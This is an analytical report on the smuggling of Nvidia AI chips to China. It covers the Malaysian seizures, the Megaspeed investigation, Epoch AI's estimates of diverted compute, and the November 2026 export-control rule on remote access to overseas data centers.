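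### Servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. The requirement also covers chips in transit, so customs officers have a reason to stop a shipment that is only passing through.

On October 15, 2026, Malaysian authorities stopped a shipment of 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The servers, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), were on their way from one Asian country to another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the papers listed them as electric components and that the shipper had no permit. The airport's customs director linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including one in June 2026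 in which officers seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone.

The false description of the cargo was there to get the servers past customs. A false end user, by contrast, hides the real buyer from the seller, and this seller may have known exactly what it was selling and to whom. The shipment also started in Asia, so investigators may have had no American export filing to compare it with.

Customs did not name the country the servers came from or the one they were going to, and it was still questioning a Malaysian firm that had helped with the shipment. China is the obvious guess for the destination. Officers kept the servers, so the $12.2 million shipment does not count as hardware that reached China.

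### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, is harder to judge because its purchases were huge and the sellers knew about most of them. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, it split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, then set up a Malaysian subsidiary that soon acquired nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS puts the imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025.

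Importing the chips was legal unless Megaspeed counted as Chinese under the 2023 headquarters test or meant to divert them. C4ADS examined the company's ownership and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. The cautious wording is appropriate because an owner can have ties to China without being a parent company headquartered there.

Suspicion that Megaspeed was diverting chips arose when American officials noticed that it had imported more than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, Tom's Hardware reported. The extra chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in undisclosed buildings, and import records alone are not enough to determine which.

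The American government has told some of its side. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
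- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company on site together with Singaporean officers.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement describes investigators' steps but does not set out what the inspection found.

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred.

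Two weeks later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a Chinese electronics executive for conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors now allege an actual diversion, not just a risk of one, but they still have to prove it. Even if they do, that would not show that all or most of the $4.6 billion went to China.

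Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, describing its business as "legitimate and lawful" and saying that it follows American and local rules on shipments of advanced technology. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it also hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. A full count, with serial numbers and locations that an outsider could check, would best address the suspicion about the data centers. Megaspeed made these statements before the indictment became public.

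Singapore's prime minister confirmed in late November that his government was still investigating Megaspeed (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). On November 10, Malaysia's trade minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. By November 13, the ministry was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and it stressed that it had not cleared any company (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Singapore complained that the United States had given it little information for its own investigation in 2025. This is a practical problem because the customs and company records are in Asia, while much of the evidence about the sellers is in the United States.

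### Traces in trade and procurement records

Researchers can look for diversion by starting with public records of shipments and purchases. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one server in the Earthmade case.

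AEOW/INPACT (2025), another investigative group, had earlier used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. It traced one route from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and a company in Vietnam to a Chinese company in Suzhou. The total value is tiny, but the finding shows how many borders a small consignment can cross.

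These totals are less than 3 percent of the $510 million in the Super Micro case, partly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Its search would miss a server declared as electric components. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s.

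The second approach starts with the buyers. C4ADS read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi (about $1.7 million). Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the chips were often a small part of large orders covering many products and vendors, which makes them hard for American regulators to spot. The contracts also went through companies with no evident credentials as suppliers of such hardware.

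Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and mapped 374 companies connected to them, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips appeared in the records. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not ended the Chinese military's access to the chips.

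Procurement records are good evidence that a Chinese institution wanted or bought a chip, but they usually do not show how it entered China. Some chips may have come in lawfully. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market after the first controls, and it could sell them there until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Chips bought in late 2025 are less likely to have come from old stock, although an A100 bought then could have been in China since before October 2022.

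### The countries that recur

| Country | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Earthmade, Los Angeles and Florida cases; Singapore fraud case; airport seizures; Megaspeed; trade data from C4ADS and AEOW/INPACT |
| Singapore | Earthmade and Los Angeles cases; Singapore fraud case; Megaspeed; AEOW/INPACT trade data |
| Thailand | Florida case; the failed orders of 2023; a Megaspeed affiliate |
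| Taiwan | Super Micro case, through the company's own facilities; AEOW/INPACT trade data |
| Vietnam | Trade data from C4ADS and AEOW/INPACT |
| India | C4ADS trade data |

Malaysia appears most often, even though its row omits the biggest case because prosecutors have not named Company-1's country. The public record supports three of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026: Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Brazil appears in none of these cases. Indonesia's only possible link is a Megaspeed affiliate that BIS listed under Malaysia, but whose name begins with "PT", the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. BIS may have had unpublished evidence about Brazil and Indonesia, or it may have expected smugglers to move there once exports to the other three countries required licenses.

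None of these cases ran through the UAE. The closest mention is from David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, who told Gerut that the UAE, Turkey and the Maldives are typical stops for controlled technology on its way to Russia or China. He was talking about controlled goods in general, and the UAE's record with those is older than the AI chip controls.

The absence is weak evidence that no chips leaked. Rybicki also notes that most export investigations take years, so a diversion in 2025 might not produce an indictment until 2027 or later. The UAE's license requirement may also have steered smugglers toward Malaysia. But Vietnam, as a D:1 country, came under the same requirement in November 2023, and AEOW/INPACT still found A100s moving through it in July and October 2024.

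## How many chips are diverted

Prosecutions and seizures cover only detected smuggling, so any total is an estimate. Researchers can add up the known cases and allow for undetected ones. They can also count sellers on the Chinese gray market, compare two countries' records of the same trade, or check whether a buyer still has the chips it bought.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate, from April 2026, was that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

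### What the estimate measures

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their speeds at 8-bit operations, without sparsity. Its case figures imply that a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s and an A100 as just under a third of one. The median is lower in physical chips, about 466,000, because Blackwells make up roughly half of the estimate for 2025.

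The estimate covers hardware that entered China in 2024 and 2025, not chips abroad that Chinese customers rent. It probably misses few smuggled chips by starting in 2024. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources had told him that large operations were running by early 2024.

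Epoch describes 660,000 as roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The known cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which it equates to a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million, and

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent.

By the same sum, the share is about a fifth at the low end of the range and 57 percent at the high end.

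Legal sales could change these shares quickly. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But approved chips are not always delivered, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026.

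### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI listed allegations of chip diversion from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve alleged cases total 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000. The other ten cases together account for about 30,000.

Epoch then adjusted for three things: some of the chips may never have reached China, some allegations may be false, and some smuggling went undetected. It ran the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. A rough version with single values shows how the total comes about:

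- For Super Micro, Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The midpoint is 106,000 H100-equivalents.
- For Megaspeed, it assumed that anywhere from none to all of 50,000 apparently missing chips did. The midpoint is 55,000.
- Adding 30,000 for the other cases gives 191,000.
- Epoch's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80 percent, which lowers the sum to about 153,000.
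- Its median for the share of smuggling that anyone detected is 25 percent. Dividing by that gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own median from the known cases is 530,000, so the rough version is close.

The detection rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty. With everything else in the sum unchanged, a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch's full simulation of the known cases has a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so doubt about this one number can account for nearly all of it. (Epoch is inconsistent about the upper limit, giving 80 percent in its main text and 60 percent in a footnote.)

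No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch drew on estimated detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It reasons that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is a sensible argument for a higher rate than for drugs, but not for 25 percent in particular.

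Some cases also surface late. Prosecutors announced the Earthmade case five months after Epoch published its estimate, although the alleged shipments dated from 2023 and 2024. Grunewald cites a later report in The Information, a technology news site, that a businesswoman connected with Megaspeed helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. If that is true, this network moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch's list. But the figure comes from two unnamed people, and it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases.

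### Looking for missing chips

The Megaspeed entry on the list is based on an inventory. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Grunewald explains that when Nvidia audited the company late that year at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not give a count.

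This matters a good deal for the total because adjusting for the detection rate scales up every case. Removing Megaspeed from the rough sum above takes out 55,000 H100-equivalents before that adjustment and lowers the final figure from about 610,000 to 435,000.

A full count with serial numbers would be better evidence than any of the statistical methods, but it would cover only one buyer on one day. Another check is to compare a buyer's servers with the electricity available to run them. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centers in Thailand together have only a few hundred. Such a comparison can show that the servers are probably not running where the buyer said they would be, but not where they went.

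### Counting sellers in China

Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI used such reports to estimate the number of sellers and multiplied it by the number of chips each sells in a year.

The number of sellers and the number of chips per seller are both very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers with about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. The simulation can produce much higher totals because a few very large sellers can account for more chips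 than all the others combined.

Epoch allowed for bigger dealers in its estimate for April to July 2025. The United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips entered China in that period, about $400 million of it through a single seller.

Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It does not require an estimate of the detection rate, but it depends on what dealers tell journalists. Dealers have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and several may offer the same servers.

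Epoch's headline estimate is a weighted average of its results from the known cases and from the sellers. Epoch acknowledges that averaging the simulated values narrows the range and raises the median. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end from either method alone, so it looks more certain than it is. Epoch's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 therefore seems too strong, since its own analysis of the cases allows for a total of 180,000.

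### China's imports and Malaysia's exports

A lawful shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as an export from one and an import into the other. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of trade in servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

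Smuggling could produce such a gap because exporters have more reason to lie than importers. An importer in China breaks no Chinese law by bringing in an H100 and can declare it as a server. The exporter in Malaysia wants to hide the shipment from American investigators and, since July 2025, from Malaysian customs. The shipping papers for the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport described them as electric components, so Malaysia's export figures would not have counted them as servers.

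Gaps of this kind also have innocent causes:

- *Freight and insurance.* Import values usually include them and export values usually do not. They add a small percentage, so they cannot explain a sixfold difference.
- *Timing.* Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Over two years this should be a minor effect.
- *Product codes.* The two customs services may classify the same goods differently, for example as servers in one country and computer parts in the other.
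- *Indirect routes.* Customs services usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to China through a dealer in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.

Different product codes or indirect routes could explain a large gap, and the two totals alone are not enough to rule them out. The gap is also harder to explain by smuggling because China's statistics record where goods were made. Servers built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should therefore appear as Taiwanese unless the importer misstates their origin.

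Some of the $3.8 billion may have been ordinary computers, or servers with chips that China could lawfully buy. Customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when discussing a jump in Taiwanese shipments to Malaysia in 2025.

Juniewicz calls the data "consistent with" smuggling, and a comparison of totals can't show much more than that. The evidence for smuggling would be stronger if the gap between the totals appeared only after the controls began, or if the price per kilogram matched that of AI servers.

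If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 85,000 chips at $37,500 each or 128,000 at $25,000, which is 18 to 27 percent of Epoch's median of 466,000 chips. Epoch's total would already include these chips.

### Why the earlier estimates were lower

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first of the main estimates in June 2025. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

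CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that order large quantities from server builders or chip makers, then send some of the chips on to China. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards, implying a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

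ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, later built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate for 2025. The table uses the medians and 90 percent ranges from Epoch's comparison of the three estimates.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Based on CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
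| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Most of the difference between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from what CNAS and Epoch counted. CNAS counted chips in a single year, and Epoch's median for that year is only a quarter higher. Adding 2025 raises Epoch's figure to 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

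The remaining disagreement is largely about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch assumed that about 83 percent were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67 percent and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumed more Blackwells than ChinaTalk did, citing the Super Micro indictment and reports from the Chinese market.

CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up a much lower share of China's computing power. Its median estimates were 10 percent of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024 and 6 percent of the capacity for running models. One reason for the difference is that smuggling appears to have grown in 2025. Another is probably the H20, which computes slowly but has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than its H100-equivalent figure suggests. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction, which Epoch counts as only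 about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took its ranges for the number of sellers largely from CNAS. An error in the reporting on Chinese dealers in 2024 would therefore affect all three.

### How much of the total has reached court

Comparing estimates of diverted chips with prosecutions requires assuming a price per chip. Epoch's case figures imply a price between $25,000 and $37,500, including the chip's share of the server's cost. The order for 27 servers in the Earthmade case falls within that range, at about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight chips.

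The main American cases come to about $3 billion: $2.5 billion for Super Micro, $300 million for Earthmade and $160 million for Hao Global. If all of that hardware reached China and cost $37,500 a chip,

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $37,500 = 80,000 chips,

or 17 percent of Epoch's median of 466,000. At $25,000 a chip, the result is 120,000 chips, or 26 percent.

These figures are generous. Counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors trace to China lowers the sum to $970 million, which is 26,000 to 39,000 chips, or 6 to 8 percent of the median. None of these percentages confirms Epoch's detection rate, because Epoch used that rate to calculate the total.

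Seizures and trade records account for far fewer chips than Epoch estimates were smuggled. If the 30 servers stopped at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026 held eight chips each, they contained 240 chips. Epoch's median estimate averages almost 640 chips a day over two years, so the seizure was equal to about nine hours of smuggling. The 50 shipments that C4ADS identified amount to about 360 chips at the higher price.

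### What Nvidia and governments say

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On December 1, 2026, he said under oath that chips had been diverted there (Deccan Chronicle, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*, 2026). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that the supply chain was "complicated and vast" and that "along the path, there are sources of leakages" (The News International, *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang*, 2026).

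Huang still insists that Nvidia obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted chips, according to The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026). That is compatible with even the highest estimates, since most of the known routes ran through intermediaries. He also told senators that he had no evidence that Megaspeed had smuggled chips into China. This challenges the estimate more directly, because Megaspeed makes up about two fifths of the computing power on Epoch's list of cases. If Megaspeed did not smuggle chips, the estimate should come down, but a large part of it would remain.

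Malaysia cannot easily confirm or dispute the estimates. Its trade minister said in December 2026 that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips there, and asked the United States for the names of importers (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). His earlier statement that there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's local subsidiary therefore carries little weight.

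The main public estimates all come from outside government. CNAS attributes part of the uncertainty to BIS's lack of resources and recommends that US intelligence agencies collect information on the scale of smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

### No estimate for the UAE

No public estimate assigns a share of the smuggled chips to the UAE. Epoch AI does not divide its total by transit country or mention the UAE in its report. CNAS modeled smuggling through "various third countries" as a group. Southeast Asian companies account for more than 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list of cases, but the list records where investigators and journalists found smuggling, and they may have looked harder in Southeast Asia.

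Epoch AI does not appear to have compared Emirati and Chinese trade records as it did for Malaysia. Its research index, *Geopolitics of AI*, lists no such study, but it does list a database that uses customs records to estimate how AI chips are distributed around the world. A country's imports can indicate how many chips were available to divert, but not how many left the country.

Comparing China's recorded server imports from the UAE with the UAE's recorded exports to China would be hard to interpret, because so much of the UAE's trade consists of foreign goods passing through its free zones. Lawful re-exports could create a large gap between the two records, and China might not record servers made elsewhere as coming from the UAE.

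## Renting chips abroad instead of importing them

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and use over the internet. The license rules largely did not cover such rentals until the November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR.

### How remote training works

A company can train a model abroad by renting a block of servers from a data center operator, often for months. Its engineers log in over the internet, install their software and upload the training data. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data, but almost all of it stays inside the building. Only commands, progress reports and saved copies of the model need to cross the border, so the engineers can work from another country without slowing the chips down.

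When training ends, the company downloads the model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. At 10 gigabits per second, the download takes

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. The company can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights under export control, but the November 2026 rule deleted the category, as Morrison Foerster notes.

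An operator can cut off a customer that rents chips, and the customer has to put its data and model on somebody else's machines. A weapons laboratory has more reason to avoid that than a commercial AI developer does. Remote access therefore probably threatens the overall American lead in computing power more than it directly helps secret military work, although a commercial model can also have military uses.

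### Why the license rules did not cover it

The EAR regulate the movement of items, and renting a chip does not move it. BIS applied this reasoning to computing services long before the chip controls. It issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

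Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) interprets the opinions more narrowly. It says that in the 2009 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer creates on the provider's machines and then sends abroad. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found that customers' use of a program online, without downloading it, is not an export of software. BIS was answering questions about particular facts in both opinions and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

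In those years the main worry was that controlled designs or software would leak through the cloud. With AI chips, the computing power itself is valuable. After October 2022 a Chinese company could not lawfully import an H100, but it could generally rent one in the United States or in any country where the chips were lawfully available. The headquarters test of 2023 did not change this, because it concerned who received the hardware.

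BIS addressed remote access in January 2026, when it eased restrictions on H200 sales to China. Under one condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. For most of that year, an ordinary sale to a Malaysian data center carried no such condition.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable." If some of those projects were already illegal, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for business they had believed was lawful. They would have a strong defense, because BIS's own opinions suggested that such services were lawful, and Wiley states that American export controls did not bar them before the rule. Senator Dave McCormick,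 who sponsors a bill on the subject, argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for them.

BIS would have a stronger case if the operator obtained its chips unlawfully, for example by hiding a Chinese parent company from the seller. The purchase would then have been a violation regardless of who later rented the chips.

### What is known about Chinese customers

Little is publicly known about who rents which chips, partly because only the companies involved hold the contracts, payment records and login records. Smuggling a server, by contrast, generates shipping papers and customs entries, even if they are false.

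An early example involves a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, iFlytek. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek used cloud providers and rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. Those chips may have been inside China, where companies still had A100s from before the controls, so the case is better evidence of renting in general than of renting abroad.

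Megaspeed is a clearer example. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). This business is separate from the smuggling that prosecutors allege. It was probably lawful before November 2026 if Megaspeed was entitled to the chips.

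The number of chips rented this way could be large. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and if Chinese customers rented just 1 percent of them, they had the use of 860. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. That is well above the $4.6 billion of imports that C4ADS counted up to 2025, but a deal can include chips that the seller never delivered.

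The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. Renting requires no false customs papers, comes with technical support, and until November 2026 usually broke no American law. These advantages explain why a Chinese company would want to rent, but they don't show how many did.

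These examples also don't show how much computing power Chinese companies rent in the Gulf. Section 744.24 applies there as it does elsewhere, in addition to Washington's separate conditions on Emirati data centers.

### What § 744.24 requires

Under the new control, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it has "knowledge" at the time that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that count as being from Macau or a D:5 country under the headquarters test. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, so operators have a chance of approval, unlike most sellers who want to ship the best chips to China.

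The license requirement in § 744.24 applies wherever the data center is located. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the exemption for American companies as conditional on monthly reports, but that exemption applies to the five-country license, not to § 744.24. An American cloud company that equips a site in Malaysia to serve a large Chinese AI developer therefore needs a license.

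The control also covers indirect access, as when a Malaysian operator rents servers to a reseller in Singapore that rents them to a company in Shenzhen. A seller cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server. Foreign-made products with a small enough share of American content normally fall outside the EAR under a "de minimis" exception, but according to Morrison Foerster, that exception is not available here.

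A data center can also take on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Suppose an operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Nvidia has done nothing wrong, because it did not know about the later plan. The operator, however, needs a license from BIS before renting out the chips this way, because the change of end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the servers stay in the same racks.

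### What 12 million TPP means in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The exact threshold is just below 758 H100s, so an operator can supply 757 without crossing it. With eight chips per server, the ninety-fifth server crosses it. At about $280,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade case, 95 servers cost roughly $27 million. The number of chips is the same for the H200 because it has the same peak speed as the H100, though more memory.

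The limit is lower for newer chips. Nvidia advertises the B200 at about 9,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which means 4,500 trillion without it. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

(Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200 would put the limit nearer 300.)

This threshold is fairly strict compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let a single buyer in most countries import 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the threshold.

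It still leaves room for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, a leading model when it came out in December 2024. It used H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100. With 757 such chips, the same run would take

2,800,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months, not counting the experiments beforehand. The strongest models of late 2026 need far more computing power than that. The threshold would therefore make it hard to train one of them at a single site without a license, but a patient customer could train a smaller model.

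TPP measures a chip's speed, not how long someone uses it. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first company gets 39 times as many chip-hours.

### Two sites, one operator

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the control just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

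A hypothetical Japanese operator rents out 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, which is 6.3 million TPP at each site and 12.7 million in total.

| Customers | Sites linked? | TPP that counts | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company at both sites | No | 6.3 million at each site | No |
| One Chinese company at both sites | Yes | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company in Tokyo, a Japanese bank in Osaka | Yes | 6.3 million | No |
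| Two unrelated Chinese companies, one at each site | Yes | 12.7 million if BIS adds customers together | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control in two ways. The rule's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while its background section refers to supplying "an entity". A cautious operator would add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

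The third row is hard to apply if the operator's software moves jobs between Tokyo and Osaka whenever chips are free, because nobody can easily show that the Chinese customer used only 400 chips. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

Focusing on links between sites makes technical sense because training one large model requires fast connections between the chips. Two sites that cannot share work are much less useful for this than one site of the same total size. But a Chinese company can still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. These 7,000 chips would be awkward to use for training a single model, but they would work well for running finished models or trying out many small ones.

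### Exempt uses and existing services

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose the products or videos they show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business, but it depends on how the customer uses the chips. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly use 1,000 of them to train a language model. The training would require a license, but the operator might notice only that the chips were still busy.

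Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to "obtain" a license or stop. Applying by then is not enough if BIS has not yet granted the license. Data centers that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

That is a threat to withhold future chips, and how well it works depends on the operator. A large cloud company that needs each new generation of Nvidia hardware will take it seriously, but an operator that bought all the servers it wanted in 2025 has much less to lose by ignoring it, at least until those servers are obsolete.

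The deadline also changes BIS's policy toward some Chinese-owned data centers, which the agency had allowed in May 2026 to keep using the chips they had. Less than six months later, a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia may need a license to keep serving its parent company.

### The customer behind the customer

The control relies on someone knowing who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons from the listed countries. But there can be several companies between the chip maker and the user, and each may know only the parties it deals with directly.

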